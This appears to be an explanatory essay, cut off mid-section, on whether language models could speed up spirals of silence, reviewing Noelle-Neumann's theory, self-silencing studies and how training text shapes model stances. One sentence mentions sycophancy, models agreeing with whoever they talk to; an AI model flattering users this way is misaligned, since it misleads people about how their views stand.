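# Can language models trained on majority discourse accelerate spirals of silence?

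## The spiral of silence and how it might apply to language models

The spiral of silence is a theory of how public opinion forms. It holds that people who believe most others disagree with them tend to keep their view to themselves. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which leads more of the people who hold it to go quiet too. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out the theory in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), alongside surveys from West Germany. She argued that newspapers and television play a large part because most people learn from them what the rest of the country thinks.

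Many people now take questions about politics and morals to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model draws its answers from patterns in text that people have written. If few people voice a view, it may be scarce in that text and scarcer still in the answers, and readers may take it for a fringe opinion. Models could in this way speed up the spiral of silence Noelle-Neumann described.

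Self-silencing is easy to confuse with opinion shift. Suppose a woman opposes the death penalty and lives in a town that favours it. If she keeps her opinion but stops mentioning it because she expects disapproval, she is self-silencing. If she comes to favour the death penalty, her opinion has shifted. Either way the town hears one fewer opponent, so a count of public statements cannot separate the two effects. But if she is self-silencing, she still opposes the death penalty and might say so again if the town's mood changed.

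### Noelle-Neumann's theory, step by step

Noelle-Neumann's theory starts from the claim that most people care more about avoiding isolation than about their own judgment. She drew support from the psychologists Solomon Asch and Stanley Milgram, who had studied how individuals give way to a group. She saw doubt about one's own competence as part of the fear of isolation, since a person who hears only disagreement starts to wonder who is mistaken. The pressure can also apply outside politics, as in an example she took from the psychologist Floyd Allport, where a householder shovels snow off the pavement because the neighbours expect it.

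People who fear isolation have a reason to monitor what others think. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that everyone has a "quasi-statistical organ", a half-joking name for the habit of estimating how opinion is divided and which way it is moving. The resulting estimate is the opinion climate, or what a person believes most others think about an issue now and will think in the near future. *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory*, a survey by her University of Mainz colleague Wolfgang Donsbach, distinguishes two sources for this estimate. Direct contact with other people mainly shows which views will get a person shunned, while the media mainly suggest what the majority thinks.

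People who think their side is dominant, or soon will be, speak freely, while those who think it is losing ground hold back. When current and expected future opinion differ, Noelle-Neumann gave more weight to the future, so a small group that believes it is gaining support may speak up more than a large group that doubts its own position.

The last step changes what everyone else perceives. Suppose a town of 100 adults splits evenly over the death penalty, and 40 of the 50 supporters talk about it but only 20 of the 50 opponents do. Anyone listening hears two supporters for every opponent. If ten of those opponents notice this and stop talking, the ratio rises to four to one and the other ten feel lonelier, though nobody has changed their mind. Noelle-Neumann concluded that, as a general rule, when people badly misjudge how opinion divides, they overestimate the side that is more visible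 in public.

Noelle-Neumann's favourite historical case came from Alexis de Tocqueville's account of religion in eighteenth-century France. As the Church fell silent, those who still believed feared they were the only ones left. "More frightened of isolation than of committing an error", they first hid their faith and then went along with its opponents. In her 1974 article, people likewise adapt their views as well as withhold them. She expected people to notice a change around them before their own opinions changed. Em Griffin reads her the same way in *Spiral of Silence*, a textbook chapter on the theory. In his account, people do not readily drop an unpopular conviction, but the wavering and the most fearful switch sides late in the process.

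Noelle-Neumann introduced the idea of a "hard core" to explain why some losing minorities in her surveys kept talking. After a long struggle, she suggested, a faction may shrink to members who will neither conform nor be silent, and who seek out people and media that agree with them. Her later writings, which Griffin quotes, add an avant-garde of artists, intellectuals and reformers who put up with isolation because they think they are ahead of their time. In her account, only these two groups can reverse a spiral, because everyone else is waiting for a signal that it is safe to speak. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici objected that the two groups were an afterthought, added to cover the cases in which the main theory fails. The objection has some force, because a theory that exempts some people from its prediction of silence needs a way to identify them in advance.

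Her claim about the media is the most relevant to language models. She argued that, beyond their immediate surroundings, people depend almost entirely on mass media for their sense of the opinion climate. Griffin lists the three properties that, in her view, gave television its power: it is everywhere, it repeats itself, and its outlets take the same line, which she called consonance. When all outlets agree, people can no longer avoid opposing views by choosing sources they find congenial. Donsbach describes a further effect, the "articulation function", in which media coverage supplies the holders of some views with ready phrases and arguments, while people without that help find their own view harder to put into words.

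According to the summary of the theory in *Examining the spiral of silence in offline and online expression* (Alkandari, Frederick and colleagues, 2025), a view in the media can silence people who disagree even if most of the public rejects it, as long as the audience believes it is the majority view.

According to Donsbach, Noelle-Neumann expected a spiral only when opinion on an issue is changing, the issue has a moral side (good and bad, beyond correct and incorrect), and the media take a recognisable position on it. These conditions exclude settled customs, where everybody already knows the rule, and technical disputes in which nobody thinks worse of the losers. Donsbach also notes that the mass media are part of the theory only because of how modern democracies happen to work. The motive for silence is fear of isolation, and any channel through which people form an impression of one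 another could in principle play the same role as the media.

Some critics also argue that friends, family and colleagues matter more than an anonymous public, so a person with a few like-minded friends can ignore the national mood. Donsbach replies that friends watch the news too, and so pass on the wider climate of opinion. Others doubt that people read the mood accurately, since they tend to see their own opinion reflected in everyone else. Researchers have gathered evidence for decades on how strongly people silence themselves.

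### Conformity, pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification

Three older or neighbouring ideas overlap with the spiral of silence, and arguments about chatbots often run them together.

Conformity is adjusting what one says or does to match a group. In Asch's experiment, a volunteer had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after a roomful of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Volunteers who repeated that answer were conforming. Conformity is part of the spiral of silence, but it can happen once with no further consequence. The spiral also requires feedback, in which one person's silence changes what the next person thinks others believe.

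Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what others think. For example, each student at a party may be uneasy about how much everyone is drinking but assume that the others are comfortable. A spiral of silence can cause this mistake, but people can also make it without being afraid of anything.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference one does not hold. A citizen of communist Eastern Europe who joined in denouncing a dissident they privately admired was falsifying a preference. Keeping quiet would have been self-silencing. Both keep the person's real opinion out of the written record, but preference falsification also adds a statement in favour of the other side.

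### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Phrases and positions with a high corpus frequency, meaning those that appear often in this text, therefore become more probable in the model's output. The pretrained model can continue any passage in almost any voice, but it is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it helpful. People, or other models standing in for them, compare candidate answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Most users see the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when they have not asked for a particular viewpoint. This answer may favour one position even if the model can argue for many others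 on request.

### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that models accelerate spirals of silence is really a chain of claims:

1. Training text over-represents the positions that people voice most.
2. Training passes this imbalance on to the model's answers and magnifies it.
3. Users change their opinions to match the answers, or they read the answers as a sign of the opinion climate and fall silent.
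4. The range of positions that people express in public narrows.
5. The narrower discourse reaches other people and the training text of later models, and the cycle repeats.

If half the people who oppose a proposal keep quiet, only the other half's objections are written down, and a model trained on that record learns from text that already underrepresents the opposition. The majority discourse in a body of text is the set of positions that appear most often in it. These may not be the positions most people hold, because a loud minority can dominate a corpus. A view that most people in one country share may also be scarce in text written elsewhere, so "minority position" means little unless one specifies the population in which fewer than half hold it.

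A language model can reproduce an imbalance in its training text or magnify it. Suppose 70% of the relevant text favours a policy and 30% opposes it. If a model's answers split 70 to 30, its users would get roughly the impression they could have got by reading the text. A model that gives every user the more common position turns that split into 100 to 0. The hypothesis that models accelerate spirals of silence requires either something closer to the second model or a model of the first kind that reaches many people who would not have read the text.

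Users can find a language model's answer persuasive without fearing anyone. For the answer to silence them, they have to treat it as evidence of what other people think. This second effect is less obvious than it sounds, because a chatbot cannot shun anyone and a private conversation with one carries no social risk. In Donsbach's terms, a model could stand in for the media, which suggest what the majority thinks, but hardly for the neighbours who do the shunning.

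The comparison with television favours the hypothesis in some respects, since a few models answer a great many people and may give each of them the same default answer over and over. But a chatbot user, unlike someone watching the evening news, can ask for the opposite case. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which is called sycophancy, so someone with a rare view may come away thinking it is quite respectable. Even the articulation function can work against the hypothesis as well as for it, since a model will usually help someone put an unpopular argument into words if asked.

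Public expression might narrow without any of this. In co-writing, people accept or edit text that a model suggests. If thousands of them accept similar suggestions, their writing will converge without any change in their opinions or their willingness to speak. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across many writers, even if each text improves. It would satisfy the fourth premise on its own, so evidence of narrower writing does not by itself show that anyone has been silenced.

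The process would be a spiral only if the narrower discourse fed back into it. This could happen quickly, as people read and hear one another, and slowly, as the text is used to train the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues) describes the slow route, in which models learn human beliefs, reinforce them through their output, absorb the reinforced beliefs and pass them back to users. It concerns how beliefs become entrenched, which is a shift in opinion. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the name of Noelle-Neumann's theory but studies whether majorities come to dominate in groups of models talking to one another. As the paper points out, the theory's psychological explanation does not carry over directly to models, and whether people fall silent is a separate question.

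Spirals of silence existed long before chatbots, so models accelerate one if public expression of a position falls faster or further than it would have without them. Suppose 30 of the town's 100 adults voice a view this year, and that without models 24 would voice it next year and the number would eventually settle at 20. If models bring the number down to 20 by next year, it has fallen faster, even if it stops there. If it falls at the old pace but settles at 12, it has fallen further. A fall from 30 to 24 next year with models in use shows no acceleration, since it would have happened anyway. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without models, so they have to approximate it, for instance by studying people who did not use one. They also have to ask how many adults still hold the view in private, because the number who voice it also falls when people change their minds.

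All five premises are empirical, and researchers could find any of them false by comparing training text with surveys, comparing models' answers with training text, running experiments on users, or following public writing and successive models over the years. The last method takes the longest, and calling the effect a "spiral" depends on it.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The size of each effect also matters. If models inherit a strong lean but only a few users fall silent because of it, the later steps can build only on those few users' silence. And if users change their opinions without silencing themselves, models may still be making public debate more uniform, but through persuasion rather than the process Noelle-Neumann described.

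## How strongly people silence themselves when they feel outnumbered

A chatbot can speed up self-silencing only if people already hold back when they feel outnumbered. Noelle-Neumann measured this effect with her "railway test", in which she asked people whether they would discuss a disputed issue with strangers on a train. Most later researchers kept the basic method. They ask people what they think, what they believe others think and how willing they are to speak, then compare those who feel they are in the minority with everyone else.

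### The average effect

In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled the results of 17 of these studies into one estimate, a method called meta-analysis, and they published a second meta-analysis in 2007. Both times they found an effect in the direction the theory predicts, which Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, describe as small but statistically significant. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, then pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of r = .10 between how much support people perceive for their opinion and whether they express it, and concluded that the relationship is stronger and more robust than earlier researchers had thought.

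The average correlation of .10 is still weak on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which here is 1%. In a town of 100 adults where 50 feel they are in the majority, 50 feel outnumbered, and half of all adults speak up, a correlation of .10 means that about 55% of those who feel supported speak, against 45% of those who feel outnumbered. A listener would hear eleven voices on one side for every nine on the other and could easily miss the difference. In the town divided over the death penalty, with 40 supporters speaking up and 20 opponents, the correlation would be about .41, four times the average.

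Even the small figure may not be due entirely to feeling outnumbered. Most researchers question each person only once, so they can't tell whether feeling outnumbered causes silence or results from it. Someone who rarely talks about politics hears few people agree with them, so they may feel outnumbered.

According to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'*, some people who build and promote social media had hoped that sites such as Facebook and Twitter would make those with minority views feel freer to speak. Matthes and colleagues found no sign of this, since the correlation was no weaker online than offline. It also didn't change with the size of the audience, the audience's opinions, or the study's design.

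The largest effect, r = .34, appeared when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which they experience directly, such as rising prices or losing a job. In the town of 100, this would mean that 67% of those who feel supported speak up, against 33% of those who feel outnumbered. The figure may be somewhat too high, because the largest of many subgroup results is usually partly due to chance. But it is more than three times the average, and it is some evidence against Noelle-Neumann's view that people fear the anonymous public most.

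Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022), in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks*, found that people silenced themselves more in front of those close to them whether they felt outnumbered in the country as a whole or only within their own circle. So the national mood can affect what people say to family and friends, even if none of them share it. The researchers attribute the greater silence among close ties to what people have to lose. A person probably disagrees with distant acquaintances more often than with close friends, but falling out with an acquaintance does less harm.

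A 2022 poll of about 1,500 Americans, described in the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*, seems to contradict this. In it, 45% worried about expressing their views to their immediate family, and 62% worried about speaking out publicly in their community. But the poll measures how many people are wary in each setting, while the correlation of .34 measures how much quieter a person becomes on believing they are outnumbered. Most people may be relaxed at home, while someone who disagrees with everyone there has a strong reason to avoid the subject.

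### Unposted opinions on Reddit

Posts don't show the opinions that people kept to themselves, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied self-silencing online by surveying members of political subreddits, which are individual forums on Reddit. They had the language model GPT-4 propose contested topics, each with two opposing positions, and asked active members to check that the topics belonged in their forums. The final list had eleven topics, including abortion rights, military spending and affirmative action.

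Each participant then picked the position they agreed with and estimated how much most members of the forum agreed with it. They also said whether the forum should allow it, and the researchers dropped any view the participant thought should not be allowed. This excluded cases where people would withhold a comment because they considered it out of bounds rather than because they feared disapproval. Finally, participants imagined a thread on the topic in which nobody had yet made their point, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it under their main account.

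After these exclusions, 439 responses covering twelve subreddits remained. In 72.1% of the cases where participants believed they were in the minority, they were unlikely to post. They rated their likelihood of posting 3.01 on average in these cases, compared with 4.15 when they believed the majority agreed with them. Averaged over the topics, participants were about half as likely to post when they believed they were in the minority.

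The spiral of silence accounts for at most part of the 72.1%. Participants who thought the majority was on their side were also unlikely to post about half the time (the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8% for the share likely to post). Most people on Reddit read more than they write. The difference to explain is between roughly 50% and 72%, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under .2, about twice the average in the meta-analysis. When Zhao and colleagues controlled for how often people post, how strongly they held the view and similar factors, the gap in the ratings shrank by a third, from 1.14 points to 0.76.

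The effective sample is also smaller than 439, because those responses came from 58 people who each answered about several topics. Judging by the reported averages, only about a quarter of the responses, somewhat over 100, concerned views that the participant thought unpopular. The share of minority views that people said they would post ranged from 13.3% on one topic to 50.0% on another, but each topic's figure rests on a handful of answers. All the responses describe what people thought they would do in an imagined thread. Zhao and colleagues point out that people might behave differently in a real one, and that a survey of this kind cannot show that feeling outnumbered causes the silence.

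The size of the gap depended on the forum. On r/politics, members rated their likelihood of posting at 3.15 when they felt in the majority and 1.68 when they felt outnumbered. On r/conservative, the ratings were 3.98 and 3.10. The gap was narrower in communities that members saw as more diverse, by 0.29 points for each standard deviation of perceived diversity. It was wider where moderators removed more posts, by 0.31 points per standard deviation, although the researchers had expected strict moderation to make people feel safer. They suggest that members who don't know why a post was removed may assume it was because of the opinion it expressed.

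Both findings were barely statistically significant, and the removal rates come from only twelve forums. Some participants were more willing to post a view where it was unpopular than where it was popular, but only on r/changemyview, where people post opinions to hear objections, and r/conspiracy. Those two forums have the highest and lowest removal rates of the twelve. Forum members' expectations of one another probably matter more than how many posts moderators delete.

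Voting helps separate fear of disapproval from lack of interest, because nobody can see who upvoted a comment. If people silence themselves because they fear disapproval, they should do so less when voting than when posting, and participants did. They were likely to upvote 65.4% of the minority views they shared and 83.0% of the majority ones, a ratio of about 1.3, compared with 2 for posting. They would also have upvoted about half of the minority views they were unwilling to post. Part of the gap remained even though votes are anonymous. Zhao and colleagues suggest that members may use an upvote to mean "this belongs here" as well as "I agree", and so may withhold it from a view they think few others care for.

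The views posted on a forum can differ greatly from those its members hold. On r/politics, 74.4% of shared links leaned liberal, while 58.6% of the active members Zhao and colleagues surveyed described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing could produce such a difference, but so could other factors. The forum accepts links only from approved news outlets, and its most active posters may be more liberal than the rest. Whatever the cause, anyone who inferred the members' views from the posts would get them wrong, as would a model trained on those posts.

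### The national mood or the people in the room

If self-silencing depends on the opinion climate, it matters which climate people have in mind. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (2014) argues for the local one, drawing on older surveys in which people's willingness to speak tracked the opinions of their family and friends, or the local climate, better than it tracked national opinion.

A 2024 panel study by Kelm, Dohle and colleagues complicates that picture. They surveyed 1,286 people in three waves, with two experiments built into the survey, and distinguished between opinion in society, opinion among a person's friends, and opinion in the specific discussion the person was looking at. In *The Impact of Perceived Opinion Climates on Online Partipation*, his report of a conference talk on the study, the media scholar Axel Bruns (2022) writes that the participants were a representative sample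 of Germans. They visited a simulated discussion site about plastic packaging and genetically modified food, where the existing comments agreed with them, disagreed with them or were balanced.

People who found the comments against them took part less often than those who found the comments balanced or favourable, but beliefs about what society or their friends thought had no effect on participation. Bruns adds that favourable comments drew no more people in than balanced ones. Commenters mostly took the side that was already ahead, with 64.4% supporting the prevailing arguments on packaging and 69.3% on modified food. New comments in such a thread therefore widen the leading side's lead, even though nobody's estimate of national opinion has changed.

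The null result for friends may be compatible with the correlation of .34. The friends were not present in the simulated forum, so their opinions did not affect the social risk of commenting. At a family dinner, a speaker knows the views of the people listening. On this reading, people respond to the opinions of whoever is present. But this explanation is uncertain, because Matthes and colleagues found that the listeners' own opinions made no difference to the correlation across their 66 studies. The topics may also have contributed to the null result. Packaging and modified crops divide people, but someone on the losing side of an argument about packaging has little reason to expect ostracism.

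Noelle-Neumann always argued that spirals of silence occur only on issues with a moral side. *Perceptions of Morality as a Pre-Requisite for Spiral of Silence Effects* (Bruns, 2022) describes an experiment, presented by the communication researcher Jule Scheper, that supports her. In July 2021, participants imagined a social situation in which the people around them did or did not share their views on measures against COVID-19. Those who felt in the majority were much more willing to speak when they also saw the issue as highly moral. Their interest in the topic, self-confidence and certainty about their opinion made no difference. If this holds for other issues, studies of topics that people don't see as moral will tend to find no effect.

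Other research on the effect has found different reasons for silence. *It's Going to be Out There For a Long Time*, by the media psychologist German Neubaum, reports a preregistered experiment with 772 participants that varied how long a political message would remain visible on social media. People were less willing to post a lasting message on three of the four topics, with a small to medium effect. Their willingness to post was unrelated to whether they thought others agreed with them. They seemed to weigh the risks of posting against the benefits, and a comment that stays online for years can embarrass its writer later even if most people agree with it now.

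In an online experiment for her doctoral thesis, *Uncovering the Spiral of Silence in online political deliberation*, Juncosa Calahorrano (2025) found no significant relationship between fear of isolation, the theory's proposed motive for silence, and willingness to share an opinion. People who were anxious about communicating in general were less likely to join controversial discussions, while those who were certain of their view or thought the issue important were more likely to. The result for certainty contradicts Scheper's but fits the Reddit survey, where people who agreed more strongly with a view were more willing to post it. In a separate analysis of about 32.5 million YouTube comments, she found that insults were widespread and often drew insulting replies. Some people may therefore leave a discussion because it is unpleasant, even if most participants agree with them.

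Most of these findings rest on what people say they would do. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) came closer to a real decision in two preregistered experiments. In 2021 and 2023, the researchers asked a total of 3,152 Americans how far they agreed that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports and that many people are too sensitive about race. They then asked for permission to post each answer on a public Twitter page under the participant's own name. They never published any names, but participants had to decide as though they might.

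People with progressive answers were more willing to go public, which suggests that those with conservative answers were holding back. The researchers tried to increase the pressure by having some participants read about people who had lost their jobs over something they posted, but this lowered willingness to publish only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Participants who learned that a large share of an earlier group had agreed to publish became more willing themselves, although they did not know which opinions that group held. This effect disappeared among those who had also read about the lost jobs.

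In a further test, participants who knew from the start that the researchers might publish their views gave more left-leaning answers on average than those who learned it afterwards. Political independents accounted for most of the difference. Adjusting answers in this way is closer to preference falsification than to self-silencing, and a researcher who counted only the people who stayed silent would miss it.

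Morales and Samahita also asked participants to guess the opinions of people in general and of those willing to publish. On average, participants guessed that people in general were more conservative than those willing to publish, so they allowed for some people staying quiet. This weakens the step in Noelle-Neumann's theory where silence misleads everyone else. If people correct for silence fully, a view can disappear from public discussion without anyone concluding that it is rare. They probably correct only in part, and perhaps better on issues where everybody has heard of "cancel culture" than on issues where nobody suspects that others are holding back.

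### Whether the gap grows over time

The correlation of .10 and the gap on Reddit are evidence for the static hypothesis, that people who feel outnumbered speak less than others at any given moment. Noelle-Neumann also claimed that this gap grows over time, as one side becomes louder and the other quieter. The static hypothesis can be true even if this dynamic one is false. If 55% of one side and 45% of the other speak up every year, people are silencing themselves, but the gap isn't growing, so there is no spiral.

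Few researchers have tested the dynamic hypothesis, because that requires measurements at several points in time. Timing also matters in static studies, which may find no effect if they are done before the pressure builds or after the losing side has gone quiet. According to Thurre and colleagues, Tamás Bodor reviewed 32 studies and concluded that 28 had ignored timing or chosen the wrong moment.

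Matthes (2015), in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used a three-wave survey on unemployment to test whether changes in people's view of the opinion climate went together with changes in their willingness to express an opinion. He fitted a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person, and found that the two changed together in the way the theory predicts. This is the best direct support for the dynamic hypothesis at the level of individuals, but it covers only one issue, and one that people meet in their own lives. It also leaves out half of the loop, because the model does not test whether one person's silence alters what the next person believes about the opinion climate.

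Thurre and colleagues tried to observe the whole process in national populations. They used European Social Survey data from 195,194 respondents in 15 countries between 2002 and 2016 to compare supporters and opponents of immigration and of the European Union. They counted people as outspoken if they had signed a petition, worn a campaign badge or joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, rather than asking how willing they were to speak out.

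The static and dynamic test results differed. Over the whole period, people who favoured immigration were more outspoken than those who opposed it in all 15 countries, so a single survey would have suggested that opponents were being silenced everywhere. But people who favoured immigration spoke out less over time in France and Switzerland, and more in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the UK. In Ireland the gap changed because a minority strongly opposed to immigration, about 17% of the sample, became more outspoken, while nobody else fell silent. The other eight countries showed no significant change of this kind.

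The researchers' definition of a spiral of silence requires one side to become more outspoken while the other becomes less so. Their estimates show this pattern only in Germany, where it ran in opposite political directions on the two issues. Supporters of immigration became more outspoken and opponents less so, while supporters of the European Union became less outspoken and opponents more so. Elsewhere, only one side changed, or both changed in the same direction.

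These results could also be explained by a new party bringing its supporters onto the streets, which would make them more outspoken even if nobody feared isolation. The survey cannot rule this out because it did not ask what people thought the majority believed or record what the petitions and demonstrations were about. Computer simulations can produce much clearer spirals, including ones in which a cohesive minority silences a majority, as in *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, but the programmer decides how the simulated people respond to one another.

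### The conditions an AI effect would have to meet

A private conversation with a chatbot carries no social risk, so a model's answer can silence someone only later, when they are with relatives, colleagues or people in a forum and remember that their view seemed unusual. The issue would also have to be one on which people judge each other morally. An answer that makes someone feel alone in their view of abortion could plausibly keep them quiet at work, but an answer about food packaging is much less likely to do so.

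People silence themselves most when they feel outnumbered among family and friends, but that is where a language model has the least influence over what they believe others think. They know from years of conversation what their family and friends think about prices or jobs, and a chatbot has no better information to offer. It may have more influence over their idea of national opinion, but the evidence conflicts on whether that idea silences them. In the German panel it had no effect on whether people joined a discussion, but Eilders and colleagues read the 2018 meta-analysis as showing that people who feel outnumbered in society do go quiet in front of those close to them.

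An effect on the immediate situation would fit the experiments better, with the model changing the apparent audience when a person is deciding whether to speak. Eilders and colleagues note that readers often treat a few comments under a news article as a sign of what society thinks. If programs write some of those comments, or if a model summarises a long thread and leaves out the dissenters, a reader may see what looks like a hostile discussion and stay away.

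Suppose 10 of a town's 100 adults think they are in the majority until language models convince them they are outnumbered. If the average correlation in the meta-analysis reflects cause and effect, roughly one of the ten would stop speaking up. The estimate rises to about two with the gap found on Reddit, and to three or four with the correlation for family and friends. Any larger effect would require other people to notice the silence and fall silent too.

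## Whose majority the training text records

A language model can give people a false impression of the opinion climate only if its answers lean one way. According to the hypothesis, that lean comes from the training text, which over-represents the positions people voice most. Testing this requires deciding what to compare the text with, and people who write about AI and public opinion use "majority" for at least four things.

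### Four meanings of "majority"

A popular majority is more than half of a stated population, such as the adults of one country, and pollsters can measure it. Majority discourse is determined by counting text instead of people. An expert or institutional consensus is what most specialists, courts or official bodies hold. The developer's preferred view is whatever the company wants its model's default answer to be. That view isn't defined by what any majority thinks, but users who see it in every conversation may mistake it for a majority view.

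The four can differ widely. In a hypothetical country, 80% of adults think religious courts should decide divorces. Of every 1,000 passages on the subject in a web corpus, 950 are in English, mostly by foreign journalists and campaigners, and 90% of these oppose the courts. The other 50 are in the national language, and 80% of them favour the courts. That makes 95 + 40 = 135 favourable passages, so the view that 80% of adults hold appears in only 13.5% of the passages. International lawyers may mostly oppose the courts while the country's own judges support them, which leaves no single expert consensus. The developer may want its model to take no side on religion. A citizen who favours the courts and asks the model about them in English could get an answer that opposes them or one that hedges, and neither would show her that most of her fellow citizens agree with her.

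These numbers are invented, but the text posted in a single forum can differ from its members' opinions. On r/politics, for example, the links people posted leaned further left than the members did.

A developer can also move a model away from the majority view in its training text. According to The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*, the developers of Grok, xAI's chatbot, said they had adjusted it to seem more "politically neutral". It then treated climate change as a matter of perspective. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes an answer that set the findings of two US science agencies against the claims of people who deny the risks. A view rare among climate scientists gained space in Grok's answers because a company changed its product, presumably without any change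 in how often people write it.

A model's default answers also differ from the answers it can give. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports a test of several models on 50 public-policy questions. Models told to argue one side did so faithfully, whatever their baseline position. When the user wanted help with a real decision, the models leaned towards their own positions, to differing degrees. Since every model could set its position aside when told to, the differences in how far they leaned come from how developers set the models up, and counting the positions in the training text would not predict them.

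### From word counts to probabilities

Pretraining penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 70% of the passages that start a certain way go on to favour a policy and 30% go on to oppose it. If the model gives the favourable continuation a probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is smallest, about 0.61, when q is 0.7, and rises to about 0.76 when q is 0.9. A model that exaggerates the majority therefore does worse in pretraining than one that matches it, so most of the magnification in the second premise would have to come from later steps such as preference training.

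The relevant frequencies depend on context, because the model predicts each word from the words before it. For a question in the style of a church newsletter, it draws on the frequencies in church newsletters, and for a question in Chinese, mostly on those in Chinese text. For a plain question with no clues about the asker, it draws on the frequencies in places where people usually answer such questions.

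To match the frequencies in its training text, a model also needs enough examples to learn from. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, describes a benchmark in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Models also often confuse the histories of distinct indigenous peoples. They could similarly distort rare opinions as well as express them seldom, so people who hold those opinions might see only versions they would not defend.

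Developers alter the counts before training starts by choosing which languages and websites to include and what to throw away. *Insidious by Design* (2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that described training text as "skewed toward English, toward the Global North". *Insidious by Design* argues that models can write about African thinkers when asked, but frame ordinary questions about progress or ambition with concepts from elsewhere. Researchers could not detect this framing by counting names and topics alone.

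Filtering training text can remove minority writing by accident. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, warn that programs for detecting machine-written text may be biased against uncommon uses of language, so that filtering with them discards unusual human writing. This is a position paper, and the size of the loss is an open question.

If one article appears on a thousand websites, a model may learn from it a thousand times, although only one person wrote it. Developers usually delete exact copies, but partly rewritten ones are harder to catch. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher in Barcelona, suggests in Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech* (2026) that developers check their data so they don't treat thousands of copies of a state's message as thousands of independent voices.

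### Tracing a model's stance to its training text

Some of the best evidence that training text affects a model's stance concerns this kind of copying. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an official study app. They searched for long passages shared with CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, contained a match. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with a match ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the copying happened elsewhere on the web.

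Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly, by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. The models had probably seen the text in training.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2 on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same events, or a random sample of Chinese web text. They used the open version with 13 billion parameters, which had seen little Chinese in its original training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets shifted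 its answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the procedure the same. But the model was small and had little prior ability in Chinese, so the new articles could have affected it more than they would a commercial model, which is trained on them mixed with vastly more text. The evidence for commercial models comes from comparing their answers in different languages. Research assistants who did not know which answer was which judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version of a question more favourable to China's government than its answer to the English version 75.3% of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version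 about as often as chance would predict.

The effect did not weaken in larger models. With another model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the later GPT-4o. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models' answers in the local language were also more favorable to governments where the press was less free. That result is a correlation, and the researchers base their argument on all six of their studies together.

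A government that scripts the news adds text on one side of an issue, while a spiral of silence leaves text missing on the other. Both should change the relative frequency of views in the same way. If a corpus has 50 favourable and 50 critical passages, adding 50 favourable ones raises the favourable share to 67%, and so does deleting 25 critical ones. Waight and colleagues name censorship as the counterpart of scripting, though their experiment only added text. It shows that a lopsided record can tilt a model, but not how lopsided ordinary self-silencing makes the record. The spiral-of-silence effect found in surveys is weak on average, and would produce a much smaller imbalance than a propaganda department does.

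### Which groups models resemble

Researchers can also check whose opinions a model's answers match. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) used questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each question, it compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of each demographic group's answers.

The score in such audits measures how far a group's answers would have to move to match the model's. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Half of a group picks the first option and half the second, while the model always picks the second. Half of the group's answers would have to move one step, so the average distance is 0.5. Dividing this by the largest possible distance, 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of about 0.83. Averaging the scores over hundreds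 of questions gives a ranking of groups by how closely their answers match the model's.

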